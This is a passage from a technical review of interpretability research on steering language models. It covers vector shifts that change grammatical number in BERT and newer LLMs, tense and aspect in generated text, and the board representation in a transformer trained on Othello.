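The difference is large, but it may partly reflect the length of the shifts. The formula moves a vector in proportion to its coordinates in the subspace. On average, eight random dimensions out of 768 contain about 1 per cent of a vector's squared length, or a tenth of its length, so α = 5 moves the vector by about half its length. If a neutral word has only small coordinates in the number subspace, the number shift barely moves it. The test therefore shows that the shift has little effect on neutral words. The shift moves the vectors of nouns and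 verbs further, and the test does not show that it preserves the other information in them.

Hao and Linzen repeated the main experiment on 25 versions of BERT, each trained from different random initial weights, and got similar results, so the finding is not specific to one training run. But all 25 models share the same architecture, and all the sentences came from the same templates. Hao and Linzen note that in more natural text, BERT might also choose the verb based on the wider context or on which words usually occur together.

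They also point out that their method can't rule out that a model uses a linear encoding. If a shift fails, iterative nullspace projection may have missed the right directions, as it did at first in the upper layers.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the exact procedure on a recent language model, but three studies from 2026 test the main conclusions with other methods.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, found the same movement of number through the layers in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, including two Llama models. These models read left to right and predict the next word, so the place to look for the verb's number is the last word before the verb. For sentences like "The man near the cabinet is", the subject's position had the most influence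 in early layers, the words in between in middle layers, and the last word before the verb in late layers.

They ran the model on a matching pair of sentences, one with "man" and one with "men", and replaced one vector's coordinate along a single direction with the other vector's coordinate. The new value always comes from a real sentence, so the method doesn't need a strength α. They trained the direction to make this replacement change the model's output, whereas a probe learns only to predict a label. A direction trained in one language also worked in others, especially those with similar grammar.

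Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, shows that a plain reflection can be enough. In six models, Schiffman looked for a direction along which the vectors vary and to which the choice between singular and plural verbs is sensitive. A single direction q at the last word was enough in each model. The reflection is

h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·q) q

where q has length 1 and μ is the average vector. Subtracting μ deals with an off-centre encoding, and the shift goes no further than the mirror image.

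The table shows the probability that a prompt with a plural subject favours plural verbs more than a prompt with a singular subject does. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0.5 and complete reversal gives 0.

| Model | No shift | Direction erased | Direction reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
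| Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 (9 billion) | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For example, after "The key next to the cabinets", the reflection lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. A version that adjusted the strength at each word also worked in longer texts. GPT-2 Medium generated "all men is created equal", and Llama generated "artificial intelligence have", although Schiffman had used only "is", "are", "was" and "were" to find the direction.

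After erasure, the models scored well below chance (0.5). The prompts contain a distractor noun of the opposite number, like "cabinets", and the models probably relied on it once the subject's number was gone. A score below chance therefore does not always prove a reversal. Hao and Linzen's example sentences also contain distractors, but their main experiment shifted every position, which should have reversed the distractor's number too. A model that relied on the distractor would then have chosen the right verb, so distractors are unlikely to explain the 84.6 per cent.

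Schiffman's shifts are all in late layers, and those in GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2 are in the last layer. Like the shift at BERT's layer 12, they show that an experimenter can control the verb but reveal little about how the model gets the number from the subject.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) question whether singular and plural are opposites. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden vector into a small number of features from a large learned set. In three models, almost all the word-vector features that affected agreement were strong for plural nouns and weak for singular ones. The models seem to mark the plural, with the singular as the default.

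This made plural subjects easier to change in two of the models. In sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees", Solinsky and Pakhomov gave the strongest plural feature the value it has in the singular version. In Pythia-70M, this closed 64 per cent of the gap in verb preference between the two versions, and the opposite change closed 21 per cent. The figures for Gemma-2-2B were 56 and 26 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opposite change worked better, closing 69 per cent of the gap compared with 46 per cent.

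A default singular could be a problem for Hao and Linzen's formula, which assumes that changing the sign of a coordinate gives the opposite number. If singular subjects have coordinates near zero, multiplying them by −4 leaves them near zero, and the verb won't become plural. BERT doesn't seem to have this problem. If half of the test sentences had singular subjects, an overall rate of 84.6 per cent means that at least 69 per cent of those ended up with the wrong verb. In a model with this problem, subtracting the average vector first, as Schiffman does, would put the singular and plural coordinates on opposite sides of zero.

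## Tense and aspect in text generated by large language models

BERT had to fill in one masked verb, but a model that generates text may have to express a tense over several words, as in "she will have been driving". Each word it writes also becomes part of the input for the next. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a shift can control tense under these conditions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

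### A direction for every tense and aspect

Tense places an event in the past, present or future, while aspect describes how it unfolds. "She drives" is simple, "she is driving" is progressive because the event is under way, "she has driven" is perfect because the event is complete, and "she has been driving" is perfect progressive. Each of the three tenses combines with each of the four aspects, giving twelve forms in English. For example, "she will have driven" is the future perfect.

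Klerings and colleagues collected 1,543 sentences, each with a single tense and aspect. They took 692 from an annotated corpus and generated the rest with GPT-4o to fill in the rare forms. To represent a sentence at a given layer, they added up its token vectors and divided by the square root of the number of tokens. In the best layers, linear probes on these sentence vectors had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect. The scores were already above 0.9 at the embeddings, where each token's vector depends only on that token, so much of the information is in the words themselves, such as "will" or "drove".

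For the shift, they computed a separate direction for each value with a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

direction for "past" ∝ C⁻¹μ

Here μ is the average vector of the past-tense sentences and C is the covariance among them. They used a generalised inverse, which exists even when C has no ordinary inverse, and scaled the resulting direction to length 1. As with the discriminant probe described earlier, the inverse covariance generally turns the direction away from the plain average. The method handles each value separately, so it doesn't assume that past and future are opposites.

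In one Llama layer, the step from past to future was almost perpendicular to the step from perfect to progressive. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.02, where 0 means a right angle. The average cosine over all pairs of tense and aspect steps, in the layers where shifting worked best, was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. Moving a vector along a tense direction therefore barely changes its coordinate along an aspect direction.

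Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models represent tense and aspect largely independently. But two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so almost any two unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular. A right angle in one layer also does not guarantee that later layers process tense and aspect separately.

### Why a sign change is not enough

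Reversing the sign of a probe's score is enough to specify the result when a property has only two values, because moving away from one means moving towards the other. But with three tenses, moving away from the past could lead to either the present or the future.

Suppose a vector's coordinates along the past, present and future directions are (4, 1, 1), and the network writes in the tense with the largest coordinate. Reversing the sign of the first coordinate gives (−4, 1, 1), which rules out the past but leaves the present and future tied. To get the future tense, the experimenter has to raise the third coordinate above the other two, and lowering the first means a smaller increase is enough.

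Klerings and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Let t be the target's direction, s the direction of the source (the value the sentence has now) and α the strength:

- **Target addition:** h′ = h + αt
- **Full subtraction:** h′ = h + αt − αs
- **Projection subtraction:** h′ = h + αt − (h·s)s

With α = 2, target addition turns (4, 1, 1) into (4, 1, 3), which is still in the past tense. Full subtraction gives (2, 1, 3) and projection subtraction gives (0, 1, 3), both in the future tense. Target addition produces the future tense only if α is greater than 3. Removing the source is therefore useful in principle but not necessary.

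Another option is to use a direction that already contrasts the target with the alternatives. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of four tones of voice, defines the direction for each tone as its average difference from the mean of all four. Adding this direction moves a vector towards the target tone and away from the average of the other three, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the current tone.

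### Three tasks and four measures

The tasks differ in how much the prompt constrains the output:

- **Free sentence:** The model responds to one of 83 prompts such as "Generate one sentence".
- **Repetition:** The prompt shows two sentences, each followed by an exact copy, and then a third sentence for the model to copy.
- **Translation:** The two examples change the tense or aspect, for instance from "has been visiting" to "has visited", and the model has to change a third sentence in the same way.

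In the last two tasks, the shift has to override the pattern in the prompt. Klerings and colleagues excluded sentences that already had the target value, leaving 191 for tense and 211 for aspect. They did not exclude such sentences from the free generations, some of which would have been in the target tense anyway. They applied the shift at one layer and only to the latest token, but repeated it at every generation step.

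To check for a flip, they fed the finished text back into the model without a shift and applied the probes to the new vectors. This is a better test than applying a probe to the shifted vector itself, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does when it moves the vector of "jumped" towards that of an "-ing" form. LiSeCo's results showed that a shift can change how a probe classifies the shifted vector without changing the text to match.

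An output counted as degenerate if it had no verb or repeated itself too much. For example, the limit for repeated word pairs was 30 per cent. Klerings and colleagues then defined two main scores, both as shares of all outputs:

- **Efficacy** is the share that have the target value and are not degenerate.
- **Selectivity** is the share that also keep the other property unchanged, so a tense shift must leave the aspect as it was.

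They also measured the change in perplexity and used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to compare the outputs with and without the shift.

### Tense is easier to change than aspect

On free sentences, efficacy for tense was 94 per cent in Llama and 96 per cent in Qwen, and efficacy for aspect was 66 and 51 per cent respectively. Efficacy was lower in the other two tasks, ranging from 73 per cent for tense in Qwen to 18 per cent for aspect in both models. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many combinations of layer and strength.

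Selectivity was below 50 per cent on average, even though the directions for tense and aspect were nearly perpendicular. If 90 per cent of outputs have the right tense but only 45 per cent also keep their aspect, half of the successful tense flips have also changed the aspect. Klerings and colleagues suspect that the shifts were too large and changed more of the vector than necessary.

Removing the source didn't help. Full subtraction lowered the shift's success by an average of 4 per cent in Llama and 12.5 per cent in Qwen, and also reduced selectivity. Projection subtraction mostly avoided these losses.

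The size of the shifts may explain this. The average coordinate of the latest token along the source direction was below 2 in every Llama layer and below 16 in every Qwen layer. The best strengths were much larger, at 5 to 25 in Llama and 100 to 225 in Qwen. Full subtraction with a strength of 15 moves a typical Llama vector far past zero, to about −13 or lower. Projection subtraction removes only the existing 2 units or less, so its result is almost the same as with target addition alone. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much a moderate subtraction would help if the target addition were also moderate.

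The perplexity results were less reassuring than the paper's summary suggests. Klerings and colleagues call a relative change of less than 10 minor, but if a change of 1 means that perplexity doubles, a change of 10 makes it eleven times as high. Most settings stayed below 10, but the exceptions include tense in Llama's repetition task, with a change of 93.7, and aspect in Qwen's free sentences, with 240.3. A copied sentence is very predictable, so even a fluent departure from the original might raise perplexity sharply in the repetition task. Klerings and colleagues report that text quality collapsed in Qwen's free sentences.

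An output can also pass every check but have the wrong content. Llama had to copy "He has thought about this", and a shift towards the past produced "He had not thought about anything else". The output has the right tense, keeps the perfect aspect and is fluent, but its meaning has changed.

In the free-sentence task, Llama originally answered one prompt with a present-tense sentence about the sun shining. When Klerings and colleagues shifted the model towards the present anyway, the output began "I am a 25-year-old man who is a student". Another prompt led to almost the same sentence about a woman, and a third to a sentence about a 25-year-old woman who has been a vegetarian for ten years. The direction for the present seems to encode a typical kind of present-tense sentence as well as the tense. The average BERTScore between shifted and unshifted outputs was 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69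 for repetition and 0.77 for translation, so the content changed least in translation, where the prompt constrained it most.

### How strong, where and for how long

The table shows the layer and strength that worked best with target addition.

| Task | Llama, tense | Llama, aspect | Qwen, tense | Qwen, aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sentence | layer 13, α = 5 | layer 19, α = 15 | layer 20, α = 100 | layer 21, α = 150 |
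| Repetition | layer 11, α = 15 | layer 14, α = 15 | layer 22, α = 200 | layer 21, α = 200 |
| Translation | layer 13, α = 5 | layer 18, α = 20 | layer 22, α = 200 | layer 22, α = 225 |

Qwen needs shifts at least ten times as long as Llama's, and later layers tend to need longer shifts than earlier ones. Klerings and colleagues attribute both differences to the length of the hidden vectors, which is greater in Qwen and grows with depth in both models. The vectors' coordinates along the tense and aspect directions grow at about the same rate as their length, so a useful shift has to grow too. Klerings and colleagues recommend using vector length as a rough guide to the strength of the shift.

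To study position and duration, they tried shifts at different tokens in three sentences for each of the two tasks with examples. The next table shows the results for Llama with a shift towards the past. Without the shift, the output is "It is snowing" in both tasks, since the model copies that sentence in the repetition task and changes "It was snowing" into the present in the translation task.

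| Shifted tokens | Repetition | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt's last sentence | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Only the last of those verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| The last token of the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| The generated token before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
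| The latest token at every step | It was a day… | It was a year… |

Most of the pattern arises because these models predict each token from the previous token's vector. The vector at "It" therefore determines whether the next word is "is" or "was". A shift at "is" comes too late, because the model has already generated the verb. A shift at the end of the prompt comes too early, because the model is still predicting "It", which has no tense. Shifting at every step changes the verb, but also the rest of the sentence.

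Shifting the hidden vectors of the prompt's verb works only for repetition, where the model copies the verb. The shift also has to cover all the verb's tokens, presumably because the model can still get the original tense from any that are left unshifted. This resembles the redundant cues in BERT.

Klerings and colleagues conclude that shifts work best during generation and just before the verb, and that late or prolonged shifts risk changing the topic or making the text degenerate. The examples are too few to show how often this holds. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, didn't consistently reduce degenerate text.

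Klerings and colleagues used the last row's schedule in their main experiment, so some of the side effects may come from shifting more tokens than necessary. But applying the shift only before the verb requires knowing where the verb will come. They could find the place in the unshifted output for their examples, but this is harder in a long text whose wording changes along the way.

Three studies from 2026 support the emphasis on position:

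- *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares shifts along the mean difference at different positions. In a Llama model, the maximum strength in its experiments was 80 for generated tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens and 3 for both together. The strength and the number of shifted tokens therefore have to be chosen together.
- *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) lets a trained network choose a shift for each token. The average cosine between the shifts at different tokens was only 0.294, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.
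- *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) concerns the vectors from which researchers compute a direction. The most effective ones came from points where the model was about to produce the desired behaviour, not from text that merely contained it.

The last result suggests that directions computed from the token before the verb might work at lower strengths. Klerings and colleagues computed theirs from whole sentences but applied them to single tokens.

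### Grammatical features shared across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to change tense, number and gender in generated translations (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, 2025). These autoencoders, like those in Solinsky and Pakhomov's study of number, break a hidden vector into a few learned features. Each feature has its own direction and ideally corresponds to one recognisable property, such as plural nouns.

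Changing the value of one feature from f to f′ is another kind of shift:

h′ = h + (f′ − f)v

Here v is the feature's direction. The formula assumes that the experimenter keeps the part of h that the autoencoder does not reconstruct, as Brinkmann and colleagues did.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. They also trained a linear probe for each grammatical property in each language, and estimated the 32 features that most influenced each probe's score. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61 per cent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 per cent.

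So far, these results show only what the probes use. To test the effect on generated text, Brinkmann and colleagues had the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to a multiple of its highest observed value. They tested 64 sentences per setting and, like Klerings and colleagues, applied probes to the finished translations. Setting one feature often changed the tense, number or gender and rarely affected the other properties. For some properties, though, one feature was often not enough.

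The researchers also noticed that some features with a strong effect on the probe had little effect on the generated text, though they did not measure how common this was. Probe directions have the same limitation, since a direction can be used to decode a property without the model using it to generate text. Choosing features by their influence on a probe therefore doesn't ensure that changing them will change the text. Successful shifts typically needed values beyond any found in normal text, and extreme values could make the model repeat a word indefinitely.

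### Tracing tense through the layers

In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that represent tense. They built past, present and future tense sentences in English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Thai, and trained linear probes on the main verb's vector.

The probes could detect tense from the early layers onwards. Probes trained on one language transferred best to other languages in layers 20 to 30, particularly between related languages such as Spanish and Italian. Transfer to and from Hindi and Thai was mostly poor. Thai verbs don't change their form for tense, so the model has to rely on particles and adverbs.

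To find out which layers matter for the output, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used causal tracing. A typical prompt contains the sentence "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", then repeats it up to "she", so the model should continue with "ate". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of the correct verb.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the words that carry the tense, which lowers this probability.
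3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original values in one part of the model at a chosen layer, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Restoring the attention output helped most around layer 16 in all the languages. Restoring the MLP output had a smaller effect near layer 15. Tumurchuluun and colleagues infer that tense appears in the MLP at about layer 15, that attention reads it in layers 15 to 18, and that the model then passes it on to later layers.

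The method restores each layer together with its neighbours, so it locates effects less precisely than a single layer number suggests. The prompt also contains the correct verb, so a component that only copies "ate" would look as important as one that carries the past tense. The traced components may therefore partly copy the verb and partly carry the tense.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on text in seven languages and looked for tense features in layers 15 and 16. They multiplied the values of selected features by a factor α and tested the model on multiple-choice questions such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with the options "barks", "barked" and "will bark". The table shows Llama's accuracy (%) on the English questions with α = 5, for the layers where each set of features most raised accuracy on its own tense.

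| Features strengthened | Past questions | Present questions | Future questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81 | 39 | 76 |
| Past, layer 15 | 84 | 36 | 85 |
| Present, layers 15 and 16 | 72 | 50 | 81 |
| Future, layer 15 | 83 | 38 | 87 |

The largest gain is 11 percentage points, as on the present tense, where the original model did little better than chance and accuracy rose from 39 to 50 per cent. The features came from English sentences, but the present-tense features also raised accuracy on German present-tense questions from 60 to 72 per cent. The future-tense features did not help on German future-tense questions.

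These gains are weak evidence of control over tense. Strengthening the past features raised accuracy on the future questions by 9 points, three times as much as on the past questions. If it simply pushed the model towards the past, the model would choose "barked" more often even after "Tomorrow", and accuracy on the future questions would fall. One reason for the rise may be that all four of the past features in layer 15 were also among the eleven selected for the future. Strengthening them may help the model match a verb to a time word, whatever the tense.

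Weakening the features lowered accuracy by a few points at most. Tumurchuluun and colleagues attribute this small effect to other features that carry the same information. The autoencoder itself can also lower accuracy. When they replaced Llama's vectors with an existing autoencoder's reconstructions, without strengthening any feature, accuracy fell to between 9 and 14 per cent, but it stayed almost unchanged with their own autoencoder.

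### Where tense is readable, changeable and carried

Klerings and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model that Tumurchuluun and colleagues studied, so a rough comparison of layers is possible.

| Finding about tense in Llama-3.1-8B | Layers |
|---|---|
| A linear probe detects it | from the early layers onwards |
| A probe works best in other languages | 20–30 |
| A shift at the latest token changes it most reliably | 11–13 |
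| Restoring attention output recovers the verb | around 16 |

The probe results alone would not have identified layers 11 to 13 as the best place for a shift. A probe can detect the tense of "drove" in every layer, whether or not the model is still using that information. Probes also transfer best between languages in layers well after those where a shift works best.

The difference between layers 11 to 13 and layer 16 probably arises because attention moves information between positions. The peak near layer 16 probably marks where tense passes from earlier words to the position that predicts the verb. Shifting the prompt's verbs has to happen before this transfer, because afterwards attention has already copied the original tense. Shifting the predicting position can work before or after the transfer, but an early shift has to be strong enough to outweigh the tense that attention adds later.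 No one has tested this explanation by repeating both experiments on the same sentences.

Words other than verbs can also determine the tense of generated text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) looks for a set of directions that represents the year and determines the tense of the following verb. The test replaces the part of a vector along these directions with the corresponding part from a prompt about a different year. Switching off attention and MLP components pointed to the same layers and token as these replacements. Replacements from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there", did not work, which suggests that the directions are specific to years rather than encoding tense in general.

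## Disc ownership in a model trained on Othello games

A linear probe may also fail because its labels describe a property differently from the way the network encodes it. This happened with a transformer trained on Othello games. Linear probes did poorly at telling black discs from white ones. After researchers changed the labels, linear probes recovered the board state almost perfectly, and the researchers could use the probes' directions to change the model's representation of the board.

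### A transformer trained on lists of moves

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The enclosed discs then change to the player's colour. A player with no such move must pass. A list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied, but not who owns each disc, because a disc can change colour many times.

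In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in an Othello game from the earlier moves. The model has 8 layers and hidden vectors of 512 numbers, and its vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, with no information about the rules or the board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

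Memorised games can't explain how rarely the model predicts illegal moves. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it. That model's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time. A model trained on a much smaller set of human championship games did worse, at 5.17 per cent.

### Probes for black, white and empty

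Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to predict, from the hidden vector at the latest move, whether the square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates (%) on the model trained on random games and on an untrained network.

| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
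| Linear | Untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear | Trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| With a hidden layer | Untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| With a hidden layer | Trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Training the network barely reduced the linear probe's error but cut the nonlinear probe's error to 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's encoding of the board was essentially nonlinear. The nonlinear probe had a high error on the untrained network, so it was not simply computing the board from the moves.

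To test whether the model uses this encoding, Li and colleagues changed the encoded contents of one square by gradient steps, as in the recurrent language model, but with the nonlinear probe. Shifting only a middle layer is unlikely to work, because later layers still receive information from vectors that the shift didn't change. In one example, a square altered after layer 5 had changed back by the next layer. The researchers therefore repeated the shift after each later layer. They got their best results by shifting five layers, starting with layer 4.

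The researchers measured success by the moves that the model treated as legal. If the altered board allows N moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each wrong move therefore counts as two errors, because it takes the place of a legal one. In 1,000 test cases with boards that can arise in play, the average was 0.12 errors with the shift and 2.68 without it, or about one wrong move in every 17 boards compared with more than one per board.

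Another 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The model averaged 0.06 errors on these with the shift and 2.59 without it. No such board occurs in the training games, so the model could not have memorized which moves are legal on it. This is strong evidence that the later layers work out the legal moves from an encoding of the board.

### Why the choice of labels matters

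The encoding had looked nonlinear because of the labels used. Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation*, noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 during odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours during even-numbered ones. Black usually moves on odd turns, so in both cases the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move.

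This model predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to both, so ownership is a natural property for it to encode. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same.

Suppose one coordinate of the hidden vector, z, is +1 if the disc on a given square belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). A second coordinate, t, is +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is.

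| Player to move | Colour of the disc | z | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |

Black discs have z = +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and the signs are reversed for white discs. If both players move equally often, z alone gives no information about a disc's colour.

Giving the linear probe t as well doesn't solve the problem. Its score is w₁z + w₂t + b. The scores for the two rows with black discs add up to 2b, as do those for the two rows with white discs. A correct probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because the sums are equal.

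A probe with a hidden layer can compute |z + t| − 1, which is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probe did something equivalent, reading ownership and turn from the vector and combining them. If so, the probe performed the nonlinear step, and the model didn't need to encode colour.

Because the labels depend on whose turn it is, no fixed shift along z can turn white discs black on both players' turns. When black is to move, adding 2 to z takes a white disc from −1 to +1, which makes it black. When white is to move, a white disc is already at +1, so the same shift takes it to +3, further in the "mine" direction, and it stays white.

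In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the new labels to train linear probes on Li and colleagues' original model. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of probe at its best layer.

| Prediction method | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of each square at each move | Black, white, empty | 61.8 |
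| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

Even the 75 per cent score reflects little knowledge of who currently owns each disc. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared a linear probe for black and white with a simple baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. The probe scored 0.745, no better than the baseline. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.986.

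### Adding a direction to change a square

Nanda and colleagues then repeated the test of legal moves with a simpler shift:

h′ = h + αp

Here p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α is a scaling factor. They added this fixed step at every layer. The table shows the average errors over 1,000 test cases.

| Change to the square | No shift | Gradient steps with the nonlinear probe | Linear direction added |
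|---|---|---|---|
| Disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two methods are practically equal at changing a disc's owner, differing by only 0.02 errors per case. The linear shift was better at emptying a square, although an occupied square never becomes empty in a real game.

The shift probably doesn't work by directly raising the scores of particular moves, the way a last-layer shift can raise the score of a verb form. Changing the owner of one disc makes moves on other squares legal or illegal, depending on the discs around them. A fixed vector for one square can't specify these changes for every board, so later layers have to combine it with the rest of the position. Li and colleagues found that shifting only the deepest layers worked badly, and suggested that too little computation remained to work out new moves from the changed board.

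It is less clear how many layers need the shift. Nanda and colleagues found that they had to shift enough layers, and suggested this was because information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream or because later layers undo the change. In earlier experiments, however, Nanda had shifted only one layer. Those experiments used Hao and Linzen's reversal with a single direction, from "yours" to "mine", and multiplied the coordinate along it by −c, for values of c from 0 to 16. (Hao and Linzen's strongest shift in BERT corresponds to c = 4.) The first attempt, with c = 1 after layer 4, worked well. Other boards were sensitive to the value of c, and one responded better to a shift after layer 3.

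These were case studies, and the edits were imperfect. Newly legal moves often remained less probable than moves that had been legal all along. In Nanda's example, a move's log-probability rises from −11 to −4 (a probability of 0.00002 to 0.02), while legal moves on an unaltered board are at about −2 (about 0.14). The model also likely contains redundant copies of the board, because its training randomly switched off parts of the network.

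In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found that the scale of the shift in a chess model should fall exponentially with the length of the input to keep the model's outputs valid. A shift that uses the same value of c or α for all positions may therefore be too short early in a game and too long later. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) reported success rates of 88 per cent for shifts with linear probes and 41 per cent with sparse autoencoders.

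### Side effects on other squares

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained a new model of the same design on 5 million games. After some tuning of the shift's strength, shifting the hidden vector at a single layer was enough for almost perfect edits in several examples, including one that changed two discs at once.

In another example, a shift meant to change only the disc on A1 from white to black also changed the owner of B2, because the probe directions for the two squares were not perpendicular. Changing A1 alone should not have affected the legal moves, but the model gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal on the intended board. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the model encodes the two squares along overlapping directions or whether the probe had picked up a correlation between them. Either way, the model's moves were consistent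 with the board that the shift had produced.

Such overlaps add up if an experimenter changes many squares one at a time. Baldwin therefore calculated a whole new hidden vector from the desired probe scores for all 64 squares and replaced the original with it. This discards everything in the original vector that the board probe doesn't detect. In an example with a board from another game, the model still clearly separated legal from illegal moves. Over roughly 28,000 such replacements, the best results came at layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. The best layers for intervening and decoding also differed for tense in Llama.

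The model represents whose turn it is along a separate direction, which a linear probe read with over 99 per cent accuracy. When Baldwin shifted a vector along this direction after layer 1, the middle layers recomputed the board for the other player. Most of the resulting moves were right, but in one example the model gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones. This fits the toy example, in which the vector contains both ownership and turn.

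Baldwin also trained a new model on games in which the players preferred moves near one corner of the board, a property that proved harder to control. A probe identified the preferred corner with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But a probe on the original model, which was trained on games without this preference, reached 93 per cent on the same task, so most of the accuracy could come from where the discs were. Shifting the hidden vector along the corner direction changed the model's most probable move in some cases but never fully removed the old preference, and stronger shifts made legal and illegal moves about equally probable.

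### One board or many local rules

The shifts show that the model uses directions for individual squares to find legal moves, but not how it computes the contents of those squares or whether it needs the whole board every time.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* that the model has no single general procedure for updating the board. Their best guess is that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, but they couldn't rule out that it also learned a general algorithm. *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, describes such rules. For example, one rule might apply when exactly two "mine" discs lie in a given direction before a particular square with a "yours" disc.

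One participant in the discussion of Lin and colleagues' post replied that a large collection of local rules may be close to the best solution available to this architecture. A person can update the board after every move, but the transformer has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it can't use one layer per move and has to do much of the work in parallel.

Local rules are also compatible with a shared board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a neuron, found by Lin and colleagues, that becomes active after a capture and updates the encoding of the captured discs. Many narrow rules could write to the same directions in this way, and later layers could read those directions regardless of which rule wrote to them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work with a similar account, in which the model first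 updates the board and then uses it to predict moves.

The model doesn't always follow that order. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. But shifts along the board directions still worked in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without a shift. The model therefore seems to use the board even where it also has a simpler rule.

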